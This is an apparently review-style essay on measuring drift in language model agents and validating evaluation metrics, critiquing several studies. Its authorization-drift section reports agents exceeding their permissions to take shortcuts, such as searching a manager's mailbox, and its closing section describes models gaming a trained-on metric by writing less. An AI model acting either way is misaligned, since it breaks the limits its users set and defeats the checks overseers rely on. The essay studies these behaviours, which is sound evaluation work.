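*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) proposed an index for systems in which several language model agents work together. The index has 12 components in four groups.

| Group | Weight | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Response consistency | 0.30 | Similarity of outputs, similarity of written reasoning, calibration of confidence |
| Tool use | 0.25 | How often agents use each tool, in what order, and with what parameters |
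| Coordination | 0.25 | Agreement between agents, messages per handoff, adherence to roles |
| Behavioural boundaries | 0.20 | Stability of output length, new kinds of error, rate of human intervention |

The similarity of outputs is the cosine similarity between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For reasoning and the order of tools, the index uses edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one sequence into another. Rath puts every component on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is perfect stability, and averages the components within each group. The index is then

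0.30 × responses + 0.25 × tools + 0.25 × coordination + 0.20 × boundaries.

An agent's first 20 interactions serve as the baseline. The index signals drift if it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions.

Rath doesn't derive the weights or explain how to fit quantities with no upper limit, such as a chi-squared statistic, onto the 0-to-1 scale. He calls the human intervention rate "the ultimate drift indicator" but gives it a weight of only 0.20/3, or 0.067. If people had to correct every output and the other 11 components were perfect, the index would still be 0.93.

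The evidence for the index comes entirely from 847 simulated workflows, and the simulation's settings determine which outputs count as correct. Workflows with an index below 0.70 succeeded at 50.6% of their tasks, compared with 87.3% for those above 0.85, but that gap depends on how the simulation links drift to failure. Three of the six outcomes that Rath compares (human interventions, conflicts between agents and the number of tokens used) also overlap with components of the index. An index that includes human intervention will be lower where people intervene more. These results don't show whether the index would predict failures in a real system.

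Later work has nevertheless treated the figures as findings. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) states that Rath "documents" a 42% reduction in task success. It also claims that Rath's work validates its own method because both use the Kullback–Leibler divergence to track tool use, but using the same formula does not validate the method. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) adopts four of the 12 components as measures of consistency.

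*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes a different drift monitor but has the same weakness. The monitor flagged all seven drifting agents and none of the ten others, but the drift was a large displacement that the researchers had added to a simulation.

### The same index for opposite reasons

Suppose two agents prepare tax returns and the government changes the tax rates. Agent A keeps using the old rates and procedure. It makes new kinds of errors, its confidence no longer matches its accuracy, and people have to correct every return. Agent B looks up the new rates with a tool it hasn't used before. Its reasoning and tool use change, but its returns are right and nobody has to correct them.

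| Component | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of reasoning | 1 | 0 |
| Calibration of confidence | 0 | 1 |
| Frequency of each tool | 1 | 0.2 |
| Order of tools | 1 | 0.2 |
| New kinds of error | 0 | 1 |
| Human intervention | 0 | 1 |
| The other six | 1 | 1 |
| **Index** | **0.77** | **0.77** |

Neither agent sets off the alarm. But if Agent B also calls its tools with different parameters, and that component of its index falls to 0.4, the index drops to 0.72. It would then flag Agent B, which adapted correctly, but not the agent that gets every return wrong. Rath's proposed remedies include adding examples from the baseline period to the prompt, which might lead Agent B back to the old rates.

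The index could still be a useful sign that something has changed, if a person then checks whether the change was for the worse. Because it is a formative composite, its components needn't agree. But a developer who uses it should report all 12 components, since the total alone can't be used to tell Agent A from Agent B.

### Did GPT-4 get worse?

The best-known drift study shows how easily readers can mistake a change in behaviour for a loss of ability. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. Its first abstract reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and many people took this as proof that GPT-4 had deteriorated.

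Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the test were prime. On such a test, a model would score 100% by always answering "prime" and 0% by always answering "composite", without checking whether any number is prime. When they added 500 composite numbers, they found that the March version of GPT-4 nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite". They concluded that both versions were equally bad at the task.

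Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The two results may differ because Narayanan and Kapoor left out numbers with a factor below 30, which about 19 in 20 composite numbers in the range have. The March version may have identified numbers with these small factors as composite and answered "prime" for everything else.

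The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning when the prompt asked for it. Its answers averaged 4 characters, compared with 638 in March. When the prompt didn't ask for reasoning, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%, a much smaller gap. Most of the fall therefore seems to come from the June version not following the instruction to reason step by step. This is a problem for anyone whose prompts depend on that instruction, but it is weak evidence that the model had become worse at arithmetic.

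Changes in format had a similar effect on the programming test. The share of GPT-4's programs that ran and passed their tests fell from 52% in March to 10% in June, mainly because the June version added formatting marks around its code. When Chen and colleagues removed the extra text, the June figure rose to 70%. On questions that required several Wikipedia searches, format made the June version look better instead. GPT-4's score rose from 1.2% to 37.8%, at least partly because the search software could not read the March version's answers, even when they were right.

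Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between capability and behaviour fits these results well. Zou told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) used the study to illustrate hard problems in evaluating language models, including construct validity.

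### A baseline for noise

One part of the ChatGPT study measured random variation, a control that much drift research lacks. Between the March and June versions of GPT-3.5, 27% of answers to an opinion survey changed. Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice and found that 2.8% of the March version's answers and 7.0% of the June version's differed between runs. The 27% is far above both rates, so the versions did differ, but a change of 8% would have been little evidence of that.

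Setting the temperature to zero doesn't remove the need for this baseline, since Nicholson's models still varied. A few repetitions may not be enough. In Żatuchin's (2026) simulations in *The Dice Roll Method*, asking one question five times under each of two conditions gave less than a one-in-four chance of detecting even a large difference, and an 80% chance required 15 to 25 runs per condition. The two conditions could also be two dates, as in a test for drift.

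A drift test in the first version of Żatuchin's paper also failed to measure its intended construct. It was meant to detect changes in how many brands a model recommended, but its data were counts of the word "Research" in each answer. Other results in that version came from synthetic data. The corrected version withdraws them, and the simulations above are new.

Tschisgale and Wulff (2026), in *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, used much better controls than most earlier studies. Every three hours for about three months, they sent the same physics question ten times to a fixed version of GPT-4o, with the same prompt and settings. The average score was 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1, with no upward or downward trend. With 6,930 answers, they would probably have detected a steady change of 0.03 over the whole period. This is good evidence of stability, but only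 for one multiple-choice question about batteries and bulbs.

They also report daily and weekly rhythms that account for about 20% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, but noise could explain nearly all the variance in those averages. Individual answers had a standard deviation of 0.26, so averages of ten would have a variance of 0.26²/10, or 0.0068, even if the model never changed. The reported figures imply a total variance of about 0.0069. The analysis also tested nearly 90 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, so four or five should have passed by chance, and six did.

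### Keeping everything else fixed

Comparing results between dates also requires the same questions, settings and model version, but users can't fully control the version. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) tracked GPT models on the same prediction task for 18 months. The largest shift in error came within one day, after a change to the endpoint, the address that receives users' requests. *Agents of Discovery* (2025) found that GPT-4.1's average results on a physics task were fairly stable over five days.

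A dated version number may not guarantee that a model's behavior stays the same. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compared a model's answers in June and August under the same version number. One component of its bias had halved while a related component was unchanged, so a single summary score might not have shown the change. The paper's explanation is that a provider can change how it runs a model without changing the model's weights.

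Users have limited means of checking whether a provider has changed a model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) concludes that no software method reliably detects a provider determined to substitute another model. For ordinary updates, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) offer an inexpensive test in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. It compares the log probabilities of a single output token over time and can detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, but it doesn't measure whether the model's answers have become worse.

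The people or models that grade the answers can change too. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored a commercially deployed agent's interviews over several months. The study compared two reviewers' scores for interviews from the same date to separate the reviewers' strictness from changes in the agent. After adjustment for the reviewers, an index of the agent's stability rose by 0.53 standard deviations between 29 March and 10 August, but one reviewer's overall impression of the agent got worse, so neither trend could be inferred from the other. With an LLM judge, regrading saved answers whenever the judge changes helps separate changes in the judge from changes in the model being graded.

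### Belief drift

*BeliefShift* (Myakala, Agrawal and Manche, 2026) applies the word "drift" to users' beliefs, and *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (Cao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to agents' permissions. Both studies kept the inputs fixed, as Nicholson did, but the three differ in their other controls.

| Study | Repeated identical runs | Comparison over time | Separate measure of quality |
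|---|---|---|---|
| Nicholson | 20 or 30 | None | None |
| Myakala and colleagues | None reported | Between sessions of a conversation | Accuracy in tracking beliefs |
| Cao and colleagues | 4 | None | Task success |

BeliefShift contains 2,400 series of 10 to 50 sessions between a user and a model. After every session, human annotators rated the user's beliefs on scales from −1 to 1, and the model under test predicts these ratings. The benchmark separates users who change their minds because of new evidence from users who do so without any. This is an advantage over the Agent Stability Index, which counts both kinds of change as instability.

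Myakala and colleagues attribute the second kind of change to the model's influence and conclude that current models already shift users' beliefs. Their experiment can't show that, because the tested models only processed conversations written by other people or models and never interacted with the users whose beliefs they supposedly shifted.

The formula for the main drift metric, the Drift Coherence Score, is also faulty. For sessions without new evidence, it is

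1 − average cosine similarity between the predicted and the annotated change in belief.

In these sessions the user's belief is supposed to stay the same. If it does, the annotated change and the similarity are both zero, so the model scores 1 however much its predictions change. If the user's belief moves from 0.2 to 0.3 on a single scale, a model that predicts this exactly scores 0, the worst score, while a model that predicts a drop to 0.1 scores 2, above the supposed maximum of 1. The reported scores, which range from 0.57 to 0.81, therefore don't measure how well a model resists drift.

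Another of their metrics, the Evidence Sensitivity Index, is more sensible. It is the share of sessions with new evidence in which the predicted belief moves by more than 0.15, minus the same share for sessions without evidence. Random variation should affect both shares, so the subtraction removes much of it. Running the model several times on the same conversations would measure that variation directly. But the index ignores direction, so moving the prediction the wrong way in response to evidence also raises the score.

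### Authorization drift

Cao and colleagues study agents that exceed their permissions without any attacker telling them to. For example, an agent asked to draft a follow-up email might search a manager's mailbox for extra details. Each of their 648 tasks is meant to be possible within the rules but offers a tempting shortcut. A run counts as drifting if any of the agent's actions matches an entry on a list of forbidden actions.

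*Authorization drift* measures how often an agent breaks the rules rather than how much its behavior changes, so an agent that breaks them with its first action counts as drifting. It could therefore give the opposite result from the Agent Stability Index for an agent that breaks the same rule every day. *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) is closer to the ordinary meaning of drift, because it measures how far an agent departs from a neutral baseline over more than 100,000 tokens.

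Cao and colleagues ran every task four times and cite the drift rate's low standard deviation across runs, below 0.02 for each of the 13 models, as evidence that drift is persistent. But the share of heads in repeated sets of 648 independent coin tosses would also have a standard deviation of about 0.02. Much stronger evidence comes from their results for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which drifted in 57% of runs. If every task had a 57% chance of drift in each run, about 97% of tasks would have shown drift at least once in four runs. Only 66% did, so the model must have drifted repeatedly on the same tasks.

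A low drift rate can be misleading unless task success is measured separately, because an agent can drift less by getting less done. Llama 4 Maverick drifted in only 3% of runs and would look like the safest agent by that measure alone, but it completed just 27% of its tasks. In runs without a violation, it succeeded only 26% of the time, compared with 93% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. When Qwen3.6-35B-A3B worked within a framework that made it plan before acting, its drift rate fell from 61% to 8%, largely because it got less done. Its success rate in runs without a violation fell from 94% to 23%.

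An LLM judge decides whether the agent completed the task, but when a person audited 20 of the tasks, the success criteria were valid in only 70% of them. The list of forbidden actions also omits violations that nobody foresaw, so a more inventive agent might break the rules more often and still get a lower drift rate.

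## A procedure for testing a new metric

Developers often don't check whether a metric measures what it is named for. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 papers that introduced language model benchmarks. About 78% of the papers defined what they measured, but the reviewers considered nearly half of those definitions contested. Only 53% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The 53% figure is generous because it includes papers that only argued that their design reflected what users want.

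*The Proxy Presumption* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) applied stricter criteria to 17 influential papers that propose metrics for social concepts such as bias.

| Papers with | Reliability | Convergent validity | Discriminant validity | Predictive validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full evidence | 11 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Partial evidence | 4 | 12 | 11 | 3 |
| No evidence | 2 | 4 | 6 | 13 |

They do not report how well independent coders would agree on these judgements, so the exact counts are uncertain. But a few miscoded papers could not explain why reliability is so much better documented than validity.

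### Seven steps

A developer can fill these gaps by working through seven steps. The order matters because a failure at one step makes later results hard to interpret. For example, a low correlation between two metrics means little until the developer knows how noisy each one is.

| Step | The metric passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1. State the construct and its nearest rivals | Other people can use the definition to label examples | Rewrite the definition before collecting data |
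| 2. Measure reliability | Scoring the same cases again gives nearly the same scores | Take more samples, or accept that only large differences mean anything |
| 3. Compare with an independent method | The two methods agree clearly better than chance | Drop the construct's name |
| 4. Test against rivals and nuisance variables | The metric is distinguishable from each rival and still works when length is held constant | Treat it as a duplicate, or as partly a measure of length |
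| 5. Edit the inputs | The score moves when the construct changes and stays put otherwise | Redesign the metric, or name it after what moves it |
| 6. Add it to cheap baselines | It improves prediction on new data by an amount that matters | Use the baseline |
| 7. Repeat on new tasks and models | The results hold without retuning | Limit the claim to the cases tested |

Suppose a developer has invented a "knowledge-gap score". To compute it, the developer asks a model the same question ten times, turns the answers into embeddings and averages the distances between them. On 1,000 answers from one model, 300 of them wrong, the score has an AUROC of 0.78.

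### Definition, reliability and an independent check

The developer defines the construct as the model's lack of the fact that a question asks for. Bean and colleagues recommend also stating what a contested construct is not. A knowledge gap is not ambiguity or answer length, and it should differ from the variation in meaning that semantic entropy measures. But an ambiguous question with several right answers can also scatter the samples. Li and colleagues suggest collecting clearly high, clearly low and borderline examples, and asking experts which cues seem to drive the scores.

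Naming the rival explanations matters because a broad label can hide them. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) separated confidently wrong responses from responses that expressed uncertainty. Uncertainty-based detectors scored the second group higher. A detector could therefore do well on a mixture of the two while missing the confident errors, which users are least likely to notice.

To measure reliability, the developer draws ten fresh answers to every question and recalculates the scores. The two sets of scores correlate at 0.90. Li and colleagues prefer an intraclass correlation that measures absolute agreement, because an ordinary correlation doesn't detect a shift in level. If every score were 0.2 higher the second time, the ordinary correlation would still be 0.90, but a fixed threshold would flag many more answers. Li and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that an intraclass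 correlation of 0.75 is good and 0.90 is excellent. Suppose the score passes on this measure too.

An independent method must not rely on the spread of sampled answers. The developer could quiz the model on the same facts with multiple-choice questions and mark the replies by exact match. Suppose the knowledge-gap score correlates at 0.45 with the share of quiz questions the model gets wrong, and semantic entropy correlates with that share at 0.46. The knowledge-gap score then predicts quiz errors no better than semantic entropy does.

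A panel of LLM judges would be a weaker check than the same number of independent judges. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models classified the same software packages. Their answers correlated at about 0.52, so together they provided as much information as 1.6 independent evaluations.

### Distinct from semantic entropy?

Semantic entropy also has a reliability of 0.90. The developer calculates the two scores from separate sets of answers so that their errors are independent, and the scores correlate at 0.88. Correcting for noise gives a correlation of 0.88/√(0.90 × 0.90), or about 0.98, so almost all of the disagreement between the two scores is random error.

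Researchers often calculate this kind of corrected correlation under another name, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio ("trait" means construct). It requires several indicators of each construct, such as repeated runs of a score. For constructs A and B, the ratio is

average correlation between A's indicators and B's / √(average correlation among A's indicators × average correlation among B's).

If the developer runs each score three times, runs of the same score should correlate at about 0.90 and runs of different scores at about 0.88, which again gives a ratio of 0.98. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, prove that the ratio equals a noise-corrected correlation of a type that psychologists have used for decades, so treating it as a new technique is a case of the jangle fallacy. They also object that its name suggests a link with Campbell and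 Fiske's matrix, because the ratio can be calculated from a single method and then cannot reveal method variance. The ratio also assumes that all of a construct's indicators are equally good, but *HTMT2* relaxes this assumption.

Researchers disagree about how high the corrected correlation can be before two measures count as duplicates. Common cut-offs are 0.85 and 0.90. Rönkkö and Cho argue that simulations cannot settle the question, because the answer depends largely on the simulation's design. They found general agreement in published studies that correlations above 0.9 are a problem and those below 0.8 are not. Judgements about correlations between 0.8 and 0.9 conflict. Researchers in one study accepted self-esteem and optimism as distinct at 0.83, while those in another criticised grit and conscientiousness as redundant at 0.84.

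They therefore propose grading the problem by the upper end of the correlation's 95% interval. A value below 0.8 shows no sign of a problem, 0.8 to 0.9 indicates a marginal problem, 0.9 to 1 a moderate one, and 1 or above a severe one. The knowledge-gap score has at least a moderate problem.

Two measures can correlate highly without being duplicates. Rönkkö and Cho point out that biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population and still have different causes and consequences. Measures of the same thing can also correlate weakly. If one thermometer works only above freezing and another only below it, the absolute correlation between their readings is only about 0.45.

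The developer could argue that knowledge gaps and varied answers are distinct but coincide on questions with one right answer. Questions with several right answers would test this, because semantic entropy rises on them even when the model knows the subject. For the argument to hold, the knowledge-gap score would have to stay low on these questions, but it probably won't, because different right answers have different embeddings.

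### Holding length constant

Answer length alone has an AUROC of 0.72 on the developer's data. When the developer sorts the answers into five length bands and averages the AUROCs within them, the knowledge-gap score's AUROC drops from 0.78 to 0.58, which removes about 70% of its margin over chance. With this many answers, the 95% interval around 0.58 is about ±0.04, so the score contains a little information beyond length.

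The score may beat length by 0.06 overall yet do so little within the bands because a plain word count understates what length can predict. Using a word count assumes that errors become steadily more common as answers get longer. *HalluCXR* (2026), a study of models that interpret chest X-rays, reports hallucination rates of 59% in the shortest fifth of responses, 35% in the next fifth and 97% in the longest, although one model's very short outputs raised the first figure. On those data, a detector that gave high scores to both very short and very long responses would beat a word count using only length. The fair baseline is a model of how errors vary with length, fitted on separate data.

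Some detectors pass this test easily. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports AUROCs between 0.955 and 0.980 in four length bands for its detector, the Latent Critic. Among the longest tenth of outputs, the AUROC was 0.865, but that group had only 31 cases.

Overlap with a nuisance variable isn't always a fault. In a worked example, Li and colleagues measured gratitude in short comments and found that features meant to represent topic explained 78% of the variation in their gratitude score. But the topic features came from word frequencies, and people express gratitude with words such as "thanks", so they also partly measured gratitude.

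### Editing the inputs

Editing the prompt can show what causes a score to change, which correlations can't. The developer could add the missing fact, which should lower the knowledge-gap score, and separately ask for more detailed answers, which should leave it unchanged. Like an LLM judge, a metric needs to be sensitive to the construct and invariant to everything else. If the score falls when the prompt supplies the fact but rises when the prompt asks for detail, it responds to both knowledge and length, as the results within length bands suggested.

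Many edits change two things at once. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) found a way to separate the two changes in *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*. They studied detectors that flag objects mentioned in an image caption but absent from the image, an error that is more common late in a caption. Predicting these errors from a word's position alone gave an average AUROC of 0.797 across six models, close to the best detector's 0.813, although position depends on neither the image nor the word.

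To find out which detectors relied on position, Chen and colleagues deleted the sentences before an object. This moved the object forward but also removed the content of those sentences. In a separate edit, they replaced the sentences with uninformative text, which removed the content without moving the object much. If deletion lowered the score more than replacement did, the extra fall must come from position. For two attention-based detectors, position accounted for about 93% and 98% of the fall from deletion. They also found a prompt setting in which the detectors that depended on position did little better than chance.

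An edit is a weak test if the metric ignores the edited text by design. In *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection*, Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of faulty reasoning by replacing the final answer with the right one, or deleting it, while leaving the reasoning alone. For Gemma 3 27B on graduate-level science questions, an existing detector, RACE, had an AUROC of 0.24 after replacement and 0.59 after deletion, so it clearly depended on the answer. The performance of their own detector, TRACT, usually changed little, but before calculating anything, TRACT discards the lines that state the final answer, so it could hardly have failed. The researchers acknowledge that passing does not prove a detector checks the reasoning.

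### What the score adds

The developer next fits a combination of semantic entropy and the knowledge-gap score on some of the answers and tests it on the rest. The AUROC rises from 0.780 for semantic entropy alone to 0.785 for the combination. Out of every 1,000 pairs of a wrong and a right answer, the combination correctly ranks five more than semantic entropy alone.

Even this small gain may come from extra sampling rather than from the new score, because the combination uses 20 sampled answers per question and semantic entropy alone uses ten. If the scores are normally distributed, averaging semantic entropy over two sets of ten answers would reduce its noise enough to raise the AUROC to between 0.785 and 0.79. The gain would probably disappear in a fair comparison, where semantic entropy also uses 20 answers.

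Ordinary confidence intervals are a poor guide to gains of this size. *OpenHalDet* (2026) reports intervals for one detector's AUROC of about ±0.02 on TriviaQA and ±0.08 on TruthfulQA, both far larger than 0.005. But the two versions score the same answers, so they share most of their sampling error. A paired bootstrap accounts for this by drawing a random set of answers with replacement, calculating both AUROCs on that set, recording the difference and repeating the process many times. In *Grounding Probes* (2026), adding a probe of hidden states to an existing detector raised the AUROC from 0.864 to 0.924, with a paired interval for the gain of 0.050 to 0.070. This is convincing evidence of incremental validity on the data tested.

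To conclude that a metric is redundant, a developer should decide in advance what gain would matter, for instance 0.02, and check that the whole confidence interval for the metric's gain lies below it. Failing to find a difference is not enough, because too little data can produce the same result. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026) predicted that a simple baseline, which compares the wording of sampled answers, would fall within the 95% interval of at least one more elaborate detector for at least half the models. The baseline did so for both models tested, and for Llama 3.2 3B it had the highest AUROC, 0.836 against 0.691 for semantic entropy. But the two models answered only 12 and 5 of the 200 questions correctly, so some intervals were 0.36 wide, and wider intervals made the prediction easier to confirm.

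The gain from adding a new metric to an existing one must also be measured against the existing metric alone. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that combining TRACT with the best of several existing detectors raised TRACT's average AUROC by 5 to 20 points out of 100, and conclude that TRACT contributes something new. But those gains are over TRACT alone, so they show only what the existing detectors add to it. *HalluCXR* makes the more useful comparison, reporting that a model using only response length had an AUROC of 0.843, and that adding confidence, question type and one other feature raised it to 0.858.

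### New tasks and related models

So far, the developer has tested one model on one kind of question. The last step is to repeat the tests on other tasks and models without changing the score's settings.

Adding models helps less than it appears to if the models are related. The 21 models in *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) came from only six separately trained base models. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) explains the standard correction for related observations, which divides their number by the design effect,

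1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where m is the average group size and ρ is the intraclass correlation, a measure of how alike members of a group are. If a developer tests 60 models from 12 families of five, and ρ is 0.6, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.6 = 3.4. The 60 models are then worth about 18 independent ones. Testing more models from the same 12 families can never raise this above 12/0.6, or 20.

Detecting a correlation of 0.5 between two metrics with 80% probability takes about 29 independent models. With five models per family and ρ at 0.6, that means about 100 models from 20 families. This is somewhat cautious, because the formula applies to averages, and related models usually distort correlations less than they distort averages. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) suggests at least 20 models for stable estimates of variance. When very few groups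 are independent, it recommends treating the results as describing only the tested models. Desai and colleagues, whose 53 models came from 31 families, calculated their intervals by resampling whole families instead of single models.

Related questions cause the same problem. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had an intraclass correlation of 0.171, which made the design effect 5.15 and the effective sample size about 1,716. The study's published intervals were therefore about 2.3 times too narrow, although its main findings still held when the researchers compared whole prompts.

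### The claim that survives

The knowledge-gap score is largely redundant with semantic entropy and partly confounded by length. The developer can still claim that higher scores are associated with more errors for this model and this kind of question, and that the association is slightly stronger than length alone would explain. The results don't justify the name "knowledge gap", and "answer variation" would be more accurate. The score may still be worth using if comparing embeddings takes less compute than running the second model that semantic entropy requires to group answers. In that case, the developer should present it as a substitute for semantic entropy that uses less compute.

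### Is prediction enough?

For a fixed use, a detector only has to predict errors, so it doesn't matter what else it measures. If a company runs one model on one kind of question and regularly checks a random sample of answers, it can rely on any score that keeps finding errors, even a word count.

The objection fails when the metric is put to a new use. In *HalluCXR*, answer length predicted hallucinations well for open-ended questions, but its AUROC was 0.449 for narrowly targeted ones, whose answers were all short. A company could collect new labels for every new use, but people want detectors mainly where checking answers is expensive. The labels may also share the detector's bias, and more labels of the same kind would not reveal it. Li and colleagues give the example of a toxicity classifier that agrees with human labels partly because the classifier and the labelers both treat African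 American dialect as toxic.

A metric's ability to predict errors is also not enough to support causal claims. Suppose a team connects the model to a search engine and the average knowledge-gap score falls by a third. The drop alone doesn't show that the model now lacks fewer facts. The score could have fallen because the search results led the model to write shorter answers, even if it makes just as many mistakes.

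The objection is weakest once developers train a model to get low scores. The model can lower its knowledge-gap score by learning more facts, but also by writing less or by repeating the same wrong answer. Training may favour whichever is easiest. If that is one of the last two, the correlation with errors that justified the score would weaken or disappear. Even a metric that passed all seven steps could fail in this way, so developers would need to keep checking it against correctness labels not used in training.
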